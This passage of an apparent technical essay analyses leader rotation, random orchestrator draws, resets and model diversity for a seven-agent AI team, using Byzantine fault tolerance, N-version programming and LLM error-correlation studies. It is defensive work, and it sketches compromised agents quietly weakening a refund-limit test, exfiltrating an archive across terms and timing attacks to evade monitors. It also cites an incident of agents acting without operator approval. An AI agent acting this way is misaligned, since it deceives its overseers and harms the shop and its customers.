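Algorand, a cryptocurrency, uses a lottery in which each participant checks its own ticket in private. To get a ticket, a participant feeds its secret key and a public number, the seed, into a verifiable random function, which returns a random-looking number and a proof. Each key and seed give only one possible number, so nobody can try again for a better one. Nobody else can predict the number, but anyone can check it with the proof and the participant's public key.

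A participant whose number is low enough wins, and the others learn this only when the winner sends a message with the proof attached. By then it is too late to target a winner who serves on a voting committee, because Gilad and colleagues let each committee member send only one message and draw a new committee for the next step. To deal with false identities, they make the chance of winning proportional to the money in an account, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting money among many accounts.

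The lottery still depends on the seed. Whoever proposes the winning block computes the next seed from the current one with their own secret key, which they must have chosen well in advance. If the block is invalid, everyone computes the next seed with a fixed public formula instead. A dishonest proposer can therefore choose between two seeds by sending either a valid block or an invalid one, a small version of the last-revealer problem. To limit this, Algorand changes the seed used for selection only once every several rounds.

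A private lottery of this kind can produce several winners or none. Algorand draws 26 block proposers on average and ranks them by their numbers. If each of the seven agents in the refund team had a one-in-seven chance, there would be no winner 34% of the time and more than one 26% of the time. The agents could instead all publish their numbers and let the lowest win. An agent that withheld its number would only remove itself from the draw. But publishing the numbers would let everyone know the winner before it started work.

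*Single secret leader election* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) defines a stricter goal. The group chooses exactly one leader at random, only the leader knows who it is, and the leader can later prove that it won. This should work even if many participants never send a message. The paper also gives a practical version that needs very little computation but has a slightly weaker form of security.

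| Method | Number of winners | Who knows the winner in advance | When everyone else finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | One | Everyone | Before the first term |
| Public draw | One | Nobody | At the draw |
| Algorand's lottery | Varies; 26 proposers on average | Each winner knows only about itself | When the winner sends a message |
| Single secret leader election | One | The leader | When the leader reveals itself |

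Secrecy protects honest winners from being targeted, but a dishonest winner also learns early that it has won and can tell its accomplices. Secrecy also doesn't stop the planted line in the customer complaint.

### How Venice elected its doge

Venice chose its doge by a mix of lotteries and votes from 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797. The process began with the Great Council members aged 30 or over, about 480 men in 1268. A lottery picked 30 of them, and a second lottery cut the 30 to nine. The nine elected 40, a lottery cut the 40 to 12, and the 12 elected 25. Another lottery cut the 25 to nine, who elected 45. A last lottery cut the 45 to 11, the 11 elected 41, and the 41 elected the doge, who needed at least 25 votes. In the earlier rounds of voting, each person elected needed the approval of at least three-quarters of that round's electors.

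The lotteries made it hard to predict whom to bribe, and the votes gave popular candidates a better chance. Mowbray and Gollmann analysed the procedure as a protocol, assuming two factions whose members never switch sides. By their formula, an attacker who corrupts 30% of a large electorate gets their candidate elected about 19% of the time, and one who corrupts 60% succeeds about 67% of the time. In a simple majority vote where every uncorrupted voter opposed the attacker, the first would always fail and the second would always succeed. The Venetian procedure is worse than a majority vote against a small conspiracy and better against a large one. It also needs at least 45 voters, so the refund team couldn't copy it unchanged.

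Mowbray and Gollmann thought the easiest way to cheat was through the person who drew the lots. At first this was an oligarch. From 1328 it was a boy, the first one a particular official saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica on election day. Everyone knew the time and place, so a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him there at the right moment. They suggested choosing the place at the last minute and involving more than one oligarch in the choice.

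### What an agent team needs

A lottery can draw from the same fixed list of agents that a quorum needs. Ordinary software outside the agents should keep that list, and it can also draw the next orchestrator with the computer's random number generator. The agents shouldn't supply the random choice themselves, because text in an agent's prompt can influence its answer. As long as everyone trusts whoever runs the software, the team doesn't need lightest bins, commitments or secret elections. The software has the same job as the boy in Venice and is an obvious target, but it is a much smaller program than an orchestrator and doesn't read customer complaints. Cryptographic lotteries make more sense when the agents belong to different companies and none of them trusts another to run the draw.

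The draw should happen as late as possible, after the outgoing orchestrator has handed in its notes, so that a dishonest one can't tailor them to its successor. A late draw protects the new orchestrator from attackers only until its term begins. Algorand can replace committee members after a single message because they keep no private information except their keys. An orchestrator may build up hours of context that a replacement would need, so it has to stay longer, and an attacker has the whole term to reach it.

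*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) randomly selects the agents that check other agents' work. For each output it checks, the system draws a few auditors, called sentries, that run on a small model. If all the sentries approve, the output goes through. If any objects, a panel of stronger auditors decides by majority vote. Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the auditors are malicious and that the draw is unbiased and unpredictable. They suggest verifiable random functions as one way to achieve such a draw.

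The first stage relies heavily on attackers being unable to bias or predict the draw. Suppose three of 12 auditors are malicious and the system draws three sentries. A fair draw will pick all three malicious auditors one time in 220 on average, so an attacker who can't predict it will almost always face at least one honest sentry. An attacker who can bias the draw can pick those three every time, and the honest majority on the panel never gets to vote. An attacker who can only predict the draw can behave well until those three come up and then submit the harmful output.

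The main experiment in *MAS-Shield* couldn't test this. Fewer than a third of its six auditors could be malicious, which allows only one, so its three sentries could never all be malicious. But Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler defence with a single auditor, using common-sense questions. When the attack targeted that auditor, the system answered 49% to 60% of the questions correctly, depending on how the agents were connected. That was worse than the 65% to 69% it got right under attack with no auditor. When the experimenters chose which auditor to compromise at random, accuracy was 83% to 86%, largely because the auditor in use was then malicious only about one time in six.

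Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attack could exploit small models' blind spots to get every sentry to approve a harmful output, which a fair draw can't prevent.

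## How shorter terms and shared faults change the odds of harm

A fair draw stops an attacker from choosing the next orchestrator, but it doesn't make any agent in the pool more trustworthy. Suppose an attacker has compromised two of the refund team's seven agents, and the team doesn't know which two. On average, a compromised agent holds the role two-sevenths of the time, whether the team uses a lottery, a rota or one orchestrator picked at random. The methods differ only in how they spread that time out, and spreading it out makes some attacks harder and others much easier.

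### One bad term or three in a row

The refund project can be divided into seven one-hour terms. A term is bad if a compromised agent is the orchestrator during it. If the team picks one orchestrator at random and keeps it for the whole project, each term has a 2/7 (28.6%) chance of being bad, and if one term is bad, all seven are.

If the team draws again before every term, each term has a 5/7 chance of being good. The chance that all seven are good is (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%, so the chance of at least one bad term is 90.5%. In a fixed order, every agent leads once, so two terms will certainly be bad.

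Long runs of bad terms are much rarer. Under the lottery, the first three terms are all bad with probability (2/7)³, or 2.3%. A run of three can also begin in any of the next four terms, right after a good one, which adds 4 × 5/7 × 2.3%, or 6.7%. The total is 9.0% after subtracting the tiny chance of two separate runs. A run of three is impossible in a fixed order because the attacker has only two agents.

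| | At least one bad term | Two or more in a row | Three or more in a row | Average number of bad terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator throughout | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 2 |
| New draw every term | 90.5% | 34.9% | 9.0% | 2 |
| Fixed order, with random places on the rota | 100% | 28.6% | 0% | 2 |

Within an hour, an orchestrator can delete the customer database or merge a change that sends refund records to an outside address. Rotation more than triples the risk of such attacks because it gives the orchestrator role to many agents instead of one.

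Other attacks work only if the attacker holds the orchestrator role without a break. Suppose the attacker wants to copy the shop's customer archive in small pieces to avoid setting off an alarm, and any honest orchestrator who found the half-finished copy would delete it. If the copying takes three hours, the attacker needs three bad terms in a row. The lottery cuts the chance of that from 28.6% to 9.0%, and a fixed order cuts it to zero. For a two-hour attack, a fixed order is no better than keeping one orchestrator, and the lottery is slightly worse.

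Shorter terms strengthen both effects. With 14 half-hour terms, the lottery produces at least one bad term 99.1% of the time. But the three-hour copying job then needs six bad terms in a row, which happens 0.4% of the time. An attack that takes an hour needs two in a row, and the chance of that happening falls from 90.5% to 60%. So designers should base term length on how long the worst attacks would take. No practical term is short enough to stop an attack that takes a single merge, so the team has to rely on votes, tests or a human's approval to stop those.

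When damage grows in proportion to time, rotation changes the spread of possible losses but not the average. If a compromised orchestrator steals $100 an hour, the shop loses $200 on average under every method. It loses either nothing or $700 if one orchestrator serves throughout, but always exactly $200 if orchestrators rotate in a fixed order. The shop may prefer the fixed order if losing $700 would ruin it.

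One assumption in these figures that favours rotation is that an honest orchestrator undoes a compromised one's work. The attacker's two agents may be able to build on each other's work despite the honest terms between them. In the second term, one could quietly weaken the test that checks the refund limit, and in the fifth, the other could merge code that the old test would have stopped. If an attack needs any three bad terms, the lottery gives the attacker enough within seven terms 32.1% of the time, which is worse than the 28.6% for a fixed orchestrator. A fixed order has only two bad terms in the first seven, but a third is certain in the next seven. Memory that survives a handover can also carry the attack forward without a second compromised agent.

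The other assumption is that the team picks its fixed orchestrator blindly. If the shop can lower one agent's risk to 5% by keeping it away from customer complaints and other untrusted text, leaving that agent in charge beats the lottery in every column of the table.

### When the attacker keeps moving

So far, the same two of the seven agents have stayed compromised, but an attacker with more time will take over more. Suppose the attacker starts with no agents and takes over one each term. Rotation does nothing to stop this. After three terms the attacker controls three agents, one more than a team of seven can tolerate, and after seven terms no honest agent is left to serve as orchestrator.

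Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied this kind of attacker, which they called a mobile adversary, in *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*. The attacker has full control of the machines it occupies and can move to others after every round. It may take over every machine at some point, but never more than a fixed share of them at once.

When a pebble leaves a machine, the machine restarts. It erases its working memory, loads a clean copy of its program from memory that nobody can alter, and gets a fresh supply of random numbers. It needs new numbers because the attacker has read everything on the machine, including any random numbers stored for later, and could predict the machine's future behaviour if it used those.

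Ostrovsky and Yung proved that a network can keep its data correct and secret against this attacker if the share of machines under attack at any moment is small enough. Machines must also recover at least as fast as the attacker infects new ones, or the infection eventually spreads to the whole network.

The network is meant to preserve data, but its machines must also erase old data. It protects a secret by splitting it into shares, so that only a large group of machines can put it back together. An attacker who broke into the machines one at a time could eventually collect enough shares, so the machines keep making new shares of the same secret and deleting the old ones. Shares from different rounds can't be combined, so the attacker's collection keeps going out of date.

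Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, built a working version by adding regular restarts to the voting protocol described earlier. They restarted replicas even when nothing looked wrong, because a compromised replica "may appear to behave properly even when broken". A hardware timer regularly interrupts each replica and hands control to a small recovery program that an attacker can't change remotely. The replica gets new keys, and the others reject messages that use the old ones, so an attacker who copied the old keys can't go on impersonating it. The replica then checks its data against the others' and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

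The replicas take turns to restart, at most *f* at a time, because the service could stop if too many were recovering at once. A group of seven restarts in four batches. Any number of replicas can then fail over the system's lifetime, provided that fewer than a third fail within one "window of vulnerability". The window is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery, plus twice the interval between key changes. In experiments with four replicas, Castro and Liskov shortened the window to between two and ten minutes with little effect on speed.

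For the refund team, this suggests resetting agents as well as rotating the role. If the attacker needs one term to take over an agent, and ordinary software resets every agent once every two terms, the attacker never holds more than two at a time. Unlike rotation, a reset would close the agent's session, start a new one from instructions that no agent can edit, and replace the agent's credentials.

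Agents are harder to reset well than replicas. All replicas should hold identical data, so a recovering replica can check its data by comparing short codes computed from it with those of the other replicas. Seven agents will have seven different sets of notes, so this check won't work for them. If they shared a single set instead, the planted line could survive every reset.

The attacker may also work much faster than one agent per term, since a single document can reach the whole team in minutes. A reset agent has the same weaknesses as before, so an attack that took an hour the first time should take an hour or less the second. Castro and Liskov suggest using randomisation to produce a slightly different version of the software at each recovery, so that the attacker has to start over and has only a limited time to succeed. The nearest equivalent for the refund team would be to restart each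 agent on a different model, which helps only if the models have different weaknesses.

### Faults that hit every agent at once

How well resets and quorums work depends on how many agents fail together. Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, warn that replication brings "little benefit" when failures are strongly correlated, and that their own system can't mask a software error that affects all replicas at the same time. Even a rare common-cause fault can remove most of the protection that extra agents seem to offer.

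Suppose each of the seven agents has a 5% chance of being faulty during a task, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* are faulty is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of seven, times 0.05 to the power *k*, times 0.95 to the power 7 − *k*. This gives 69.8% for no faulty agents, 25.7% for one and 4.1% for two. A team of seven tolerates two faulty agents, so the chance of having too many is the remaining 0.38%. A team of 13 tolerates four, and the same calculation gives 0.03%. Adding six agents therefore makes it about 13 times less likely that the team has more faulty agents than it can tolerate.

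Suppose a shared cause, such as a planted line in a document they all read, makes all the agents faulty at once in 1% of tasks. To keep the comparison fair, each agent's total chance of being faulty should stay at 5%. In the other 99% of tasks, each agent must fail on its own with probability *q*, where 0.01 + 0.99*q* = 0.05, so *q* is about 4.04%, a little less than before.

With seven agents, the chance of three or more separate faults at this lower rate is 0.20%. The chance of too many faults overall is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0020, or about 1.2%. With 13 agents it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.0%.

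| Agents | Faults tolerated | Chance of too many faults if all are independent | Chance with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 1.2% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 31 | 10 | Below 0.0001% | 1.0% |

The last column can't fall below 1%, because the shared cause defeats a team of any size. Once separate faults are rare, adding agents barely lowers the figure. Halving the shared cause to 0.5% would bring the team of seven down to about 0.8%, lower than any number of extra agents could.

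The same numbers apply when a faulty orchestrator is replaced during a task. If faults are independent, the new orchestrator has a 5% chance of being faulty too. With the common cause, the chance is 23%, because the first fault suggests that the shared cause may be present. If the second orchestrator is also faulty, the third has an 87% chance of being faulty. After two failures in a row, the team should probably stop rotating and look for a cause that all its agents share.

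### Separately written programs that fail together

Long before language models, software engineers had to ask how realistic it is to assume that failures are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

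Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

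Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled 0 and forgot 180. Separating the students didn't prevent shared faults, since every one found in the early analysis turned up at both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

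Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and didn't claim that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply in which they accused the critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation in 1985 of why independently written versions of a program fail together. In their model, inputs differ in difficulty, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen version gets them wrong. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and 10% are hard, with a 41% chance. Each version then fails 5% of the time overall. If failures were unrelated to difficulty, two versions would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7%, nearly seven times as often. The versions still fail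 independently on any given input, but they fail together more often overall because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

In general, the chance that two versions fail together is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. It equals the figure for independent failures only if all inputs are equally hard. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions made by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. For the refund team, two different models would therefore be most useful as successive orchestrators if the inputs that were hard for one were easy for the other.

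In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

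Using different agent systems didn't eliminate shared failures. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times, but at the 95th percentile, voting only lowered the count from 429 to 419. Voting removes mistakes peculiar to one agent far better than mistakes that agents share, and swapping one orchestrator for another probably has the same limit.

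### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from overlapping text and through similar training methods, so we might expect them to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. When two models in a collection of 71 both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

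Two models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity. If the trend has continued, a team that upgrades all its agents will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to the whole team.

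*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of AI models is equivalent to when their errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. With the same average correlation, the refund team's seven agents would be equivalent to 2.1 independent judges.

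All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would be almost certain to be right. A unanimous vote for an orchestrator's plan may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems. However, the items were difficult, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, so agents reviewing a routine merge may do better.

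The 1% common cause in the earlier calculation gives any two agents a correlation of only 0.19. Raising the correlation to 0.39 at the same 5% failure rate would take a common cause of about 2%, and the team's chance of too many faults would then be at least 2%. This conversion is rough, because a correlation measured on hard questions may not hold for rare faults.

The figures for other tasks are similar or higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated unknown quantities. At that level, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

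Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the risk that all models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to a component that affects every model at once, like the 1% common cause in the calculation above. He also proves that pairwise correlations alone can't determine how often all the models fail together.

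The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it was measured on 17 problems. Software marked the answers, so an error in the answer key, or a correct answer in an unexpected form, would also make it look as if every model had failed a problem.

### How much does a mixed team buy?

The refund team could give its seven agents different prompts, different models from one company, or models from several companies. Different prompts seem to help least. Kohli tested nine judges with three prompts and two randomness settings, and together they stayed worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

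Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared these choices for programming. They had 12 models solve 224 problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt, and combined the solutions by majority vote. Voting among five solutions raised the success rate from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered far more than the language or the prompt.

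Switching to a model from a different company brings a further gain, usually a small one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this gain for models judging whether statements were true. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured it for models answering questions about images, and Chen measured it on a mixture of general and mathematical questions. The last two columns of the table show the results of Kohli's formula for a team of seven.

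| Source | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Independent votes from seven agents, same family | Independent votes from seven agents, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so they aren't comparable. Within each row, mixing model families gives the team less than one extra independent vote.

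Gorbett and colleagues also measured how often two models accepted the same false statement, which is close to what happens when a reviewer approves an orchestrator's mistake. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Mixing model families lowered the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading that activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. They concluded that the benefit of mixing families is largely an illusion.

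That conclusion may be too pessimistic for a team whose agents rarely fail. If two models each make mistakes at rate *p* and their mistakes have correlation *r*, they are wrong together with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). In the experiment, mistakes were common, and correlation accounted for only about half of the shared ones. At a mistake rate of 5%, *p*² is only 0.25%, so correlation accounts for most shared mistakes. Lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut shared mistakes from 2.0% to 1.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. This assumes that the more unusual model is as accurate as the one it replaces.

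A group of models can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Rotation could do worse than voting, because it puts a weak model in charge for a whole term, whereas a panel can outvote it.

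Measuring how differently models behave may be a better way to choose them than counting the companies that made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file compressor. Two texts that share a lot of structure compress better together than apart. After correcting for length and for how often each character appeared, they used the result to measure how similarly two models write. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen to be as different as possible gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than random groups of equal ability. The gain is modest, but the refund team could get it without knowing any correct answers in advance.

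Almost all these measurements concern honest mistakes on questions with known answers. A shared willingness to do harm could be a separate common-cause fault, and a more serious one for a team that relies on its members to object. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

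Mixing models also doesn't protect against shared notes, a stolen administrator password that unlocks every agent's account, or a bug in the software that runs the sessions. Agents could have different administrators, as Castro and Liskov advise for replicas, and some could work from the customer's original request without ever seeing the orchestrator's notes.

A team can't easily prove that such measures have worked. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli argued that when failures must be extremely rare, no feasible amount of testing can establish that separately written programs fail independently. The refund team's needs are less extreme, but it would still have to do a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that its chance of too many faults is below the 0.03% calculated for 13 independent agents,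 it would have to complete about 10,000 representative tasks without ever having too many faults, and repeat the test whenever it changed a model.

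## What happened when databases and blockchains rotated their leaders

PBFT guarantees that every honest client's request eventually gets an answer, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. In tests, dishonest leaders have exploited this to slow a service almost to a standstill without being replaced. Engineers have tried replacing leaders more often, watching them more closely and choosing them by their past performance. Each approach helps against some faults but has drawbacks that don't appear in the proofs.

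### Slow, but not slow enough to lose the job

In 2005 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a mock attack on Steward, a replicated system built to withstand Byzantine faults. Steward never stopped or gave inconsistent results, but one attack slowed it to 20% of its potential speed. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2011) report in *Prime* that they then analysed the attack on Steward, their own system, and found a way to slow it to about 1% of its potential speed.

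PBFT has a similar weakness. Each replica keeps a queue of requests that it has passed to the leader, but it times only the first one. A malicious leader can wait until just before the timer runs out, propose that request, and then wait again. Timing every request wouldn't solve this, because even an honest leader would miss the deadline if the queue were long enough, and the replicas have no measure of how fast an honest leader could process requests.

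Amir and colleagues tested the attack on seven servers with network delays like those across the United States. PBFT normally handled just under 850 updates a second. A malicious leader cut this to fewer than 30 with a time-out of 300 milliseconds, and to two with the default of five seconds. PBFT also doubles the time-out at every change of leader and never shortens it, so an attacker can disrupt the network until the time-out is very long, then stop when a dishonest server is the leader.

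Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, measured the effect of a leader that waits a fixed time before each proposal. They compared PBFT with Zyzzyva, a faster protocol of the same kind, and with their own protocol, Aardvark. The figures are requests per second:

| Delay before each proposal | PBFT | Zyzzyva | Aardvark |
|---|---|---|---|
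| None | 61,710 | 65,999 | 38,667 |
| 1 ms | 5,041 | 27,776 | 38,542 |
| 10 ms | 4,853 | 5,029 | 37,340 |
| 100 ms | 1,097 | Crashed | 37,903 |

A leader can also slow down a single client. When PBFT's leader ignored each of one client's requests until it had arrived nine times, that client completed 1.25 requests per second, while the others averaged 1,446 each.

### Replacing leaders on purpose

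Aardvark changes leaders routinely. A leader must send a proposal at least every 40 milliseconds. After its first five seconds, it must also reach 90% of the best throughput that recent leaders achieved. The other replicas then raise this requirement by 1% at a time until even an honest leader fails to meet it and is replaced. Clement and colleagues estimate that a dishonest leader trying to stay as long as possible would have to deliver about 95% of an honest one's throughput. Aardvark also replaces a leader that repeatedly puts one client's requests behind another's. In a test where the leader neglected one client, that client completed 358 requests a second, while the others averaged 465.

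Regular replacement reduced Aardvark's peak throughput by only about 3%, from 39,771 requests a second to 38,667. Aardvark's peak is low mostly because of the digital signatures on clients' requests, since removing those raised it to 57,405. But the delay test doesn't show how much of the protection came from regular replacement and how much from monitoring, because the 40-millisecond rule alone would catch a leader that always waits 100 milliseconds.

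In another test, changing the leader contributed to the failure. A single faulty client sent PBFT requests with authentication codes that the leader could verify but the other replicas couldn't. The replicas kept replacing the leader, and throughput fell to zero. The same kind of attack didn't slow Aardvark, because its replicas check a signature that gives all of them the same result. Similarly, if a customer complaint made every orchestrator in the refund team stall, the team would go through all seven agents without fixing anything. It would do better to set the complaint aside.

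Veronese, Correia and colleagues (2009) went further in *Spin One's Wheels* with a protocol called Spinning, which changes the leader after every batch of requests. A leader whose turn times out goes on a blacklist and misses its later turns. The list holds up to *f* servers, and once it is full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

The attack test of Spinning measured the effect of rotation alone, because the faulty server's delays were too short to trigger a time-out and so the blacklist played no part. With four servers and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the average request took 103 milliseconds under a fixed leader and about 20 milliseconds under Spinning. Under Spinning, the faulty server led only a quarter of the time, so it could slow only about a quarter of the batches. With a delay of one millisecond, rotation didn't shorten the average wait, but throughput was still 40% lower under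 a fixed leader than under Spinning.

Spinning was also up to 20% faster than a fixed leader when nothing was wrong. Leaders process more messages than other servers, and rotation spreads that work among them. Rotation might also speed up language-model agents if orchestration is the bottleneck, but only if a new orchestrator can start as quickly as a new database leader.

Amir and colleagues object that rotation improves average performance but doesn't make every request timely. Under Spinning, a request that arrives during the faulty server's turn can still wait the full 100 milliseconds. The average may also be worse than Veronese and colleagues calculated. By their formula, a group with one faulty server and a 40-millisecond time-out keeps at least 96% of its throughput, but the formula counts only one delay for each second of normal work. If a batch normally takes ten milliseconds, a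 group of four servers processes 100 batches in a second, and the faulty server leads 25 of them. Delaying each of those by 40 milliseconds adds a full second and halves the throughput, unless later batches grow to make up for the delay.

### Watching the leader instead

Prime, the protocol that Amir and colleagues proposed, gives the leader less to do. The servers first share clients' requests and confirm which ones they have. The leader then regularly sends a message that puts the confirmed requests in order. Sending this message takes about the same effort however many requests there are, so the other servers can work out from the network's speed how quickly an honest leader should respond. They replace a leader that is too slow, and on a stable network they settle on an acceptable one after at most 2*f* changes, or four in a group of seven.

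Under attack, Prime handled about 400 updates a second, compared with PBFT's 30 or fewer. Its extra rounds of messages make it slower in normal use, and it needed about 350 clients to reach the peak throughput that PBFT reached with 250. Prime also needs fairly steady network delays. If they vary a lot, the servers have to allow more time, and a dishonest leader can delay updates by that much.

Aardvark has a different weakness, which Ben Mokhtar, Aublin and Quéma (2013) point out in *Robust BFT Protocols*. It works only when the load is constant. It sets each leader's standard by what recent leaders achieved, so a dishonest server that takes over after a quiet period has a low standard to meet. When demand rises again, that server can keep the service slow and still meet the standard.

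The same researchers designed RBFT, which compares leaders working at the same time. Every server takes part in several copies of the protocol, each with its leader on a different machine. A group of four servers runs two copies. Every copy orders the same requests, but the servers carry them out only in the main copy's order. If the main copy falls behind the others, the servers change its leader. *RBFT* (Aublin, Ben Mokhtar and Quema, 2013) reports that faults lowered the protocol's throughput by at most about 3%, compared with at least 78% for existing protocols. The drawback is that the group does the ordering work more than once, even when its leader is honest.

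### Cloudflare's unnecessary failover

In all these tests, the leader needed replacing, but on 2 November 2020 the internet company Cloudflare lost a healthy one. In *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Lianza and Snook describe how a six-minute network fault disrupted the company's dashboard and its API, the interface that customers' programs use, for six hours and 33 minutes.

The trouble began at 14:43, when a network switch partly failed. It stayed connected but dropped some traffic. If it had failed completely, its partner switch would have taken over.

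One of the servers behind the switch belonged to a three-server cluster running etcd, a database that other systems use for coordination. Etcd chooses its leader with Raft. Server 1 could no longer reach server 3, the leader, but both could still reach server 2. From 14:44, server 1 repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while server 2 kept voting for server 3. Because the votes tied, the elections never produced a leader that server 1 could reach. The cluster can't change data during an election, so it could only answer queries until the switch recovered.

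A minute later the problem spread to two groups of ordinary databases, which used etcd to report that their main database was healthy. When those reports failed, the management software automatically promoted a replica in each group. No data was lost, but because of a defect in that software, every promotion forced the group to rebuild all its other replicas.

One group recovered quickly. The other handled logins and depended on a replica for most of its queries, so its new main database was soon overloaded. Staff slowed less urgent work, such as emails, and sent some queries to a second data centre. That helped the API but made the dashboard worse, because user sessions couldn't move between data centres as easily. At the worst point, a quarter of API queries failed and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. Service returned to normal at 21:20, when the first replica was ready.

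Lianza and Snook accepted in a postscript that "omission fault" is a better term than the one in their title, since the switch lost messages and no server sent false ones. Preventing the outage did not require a voting protocol designed to tolerate false messages. Cloudflare fixed the rebuild defect and changed its settings so that at least one database would be slower to promote a replica.

The refund team could make the same mistake. If its orchestrator is healthy but can't reach the program that monitors its progress, an automatic replacement might start planning from scratch and leave the workers with two sets of instructions. The trigger for replacement should distinguish an orchestrator that has stopped from one that the monitor can't reach. The team should also rehearse the handover before automating it.

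### Leaving failed leaders off the rota

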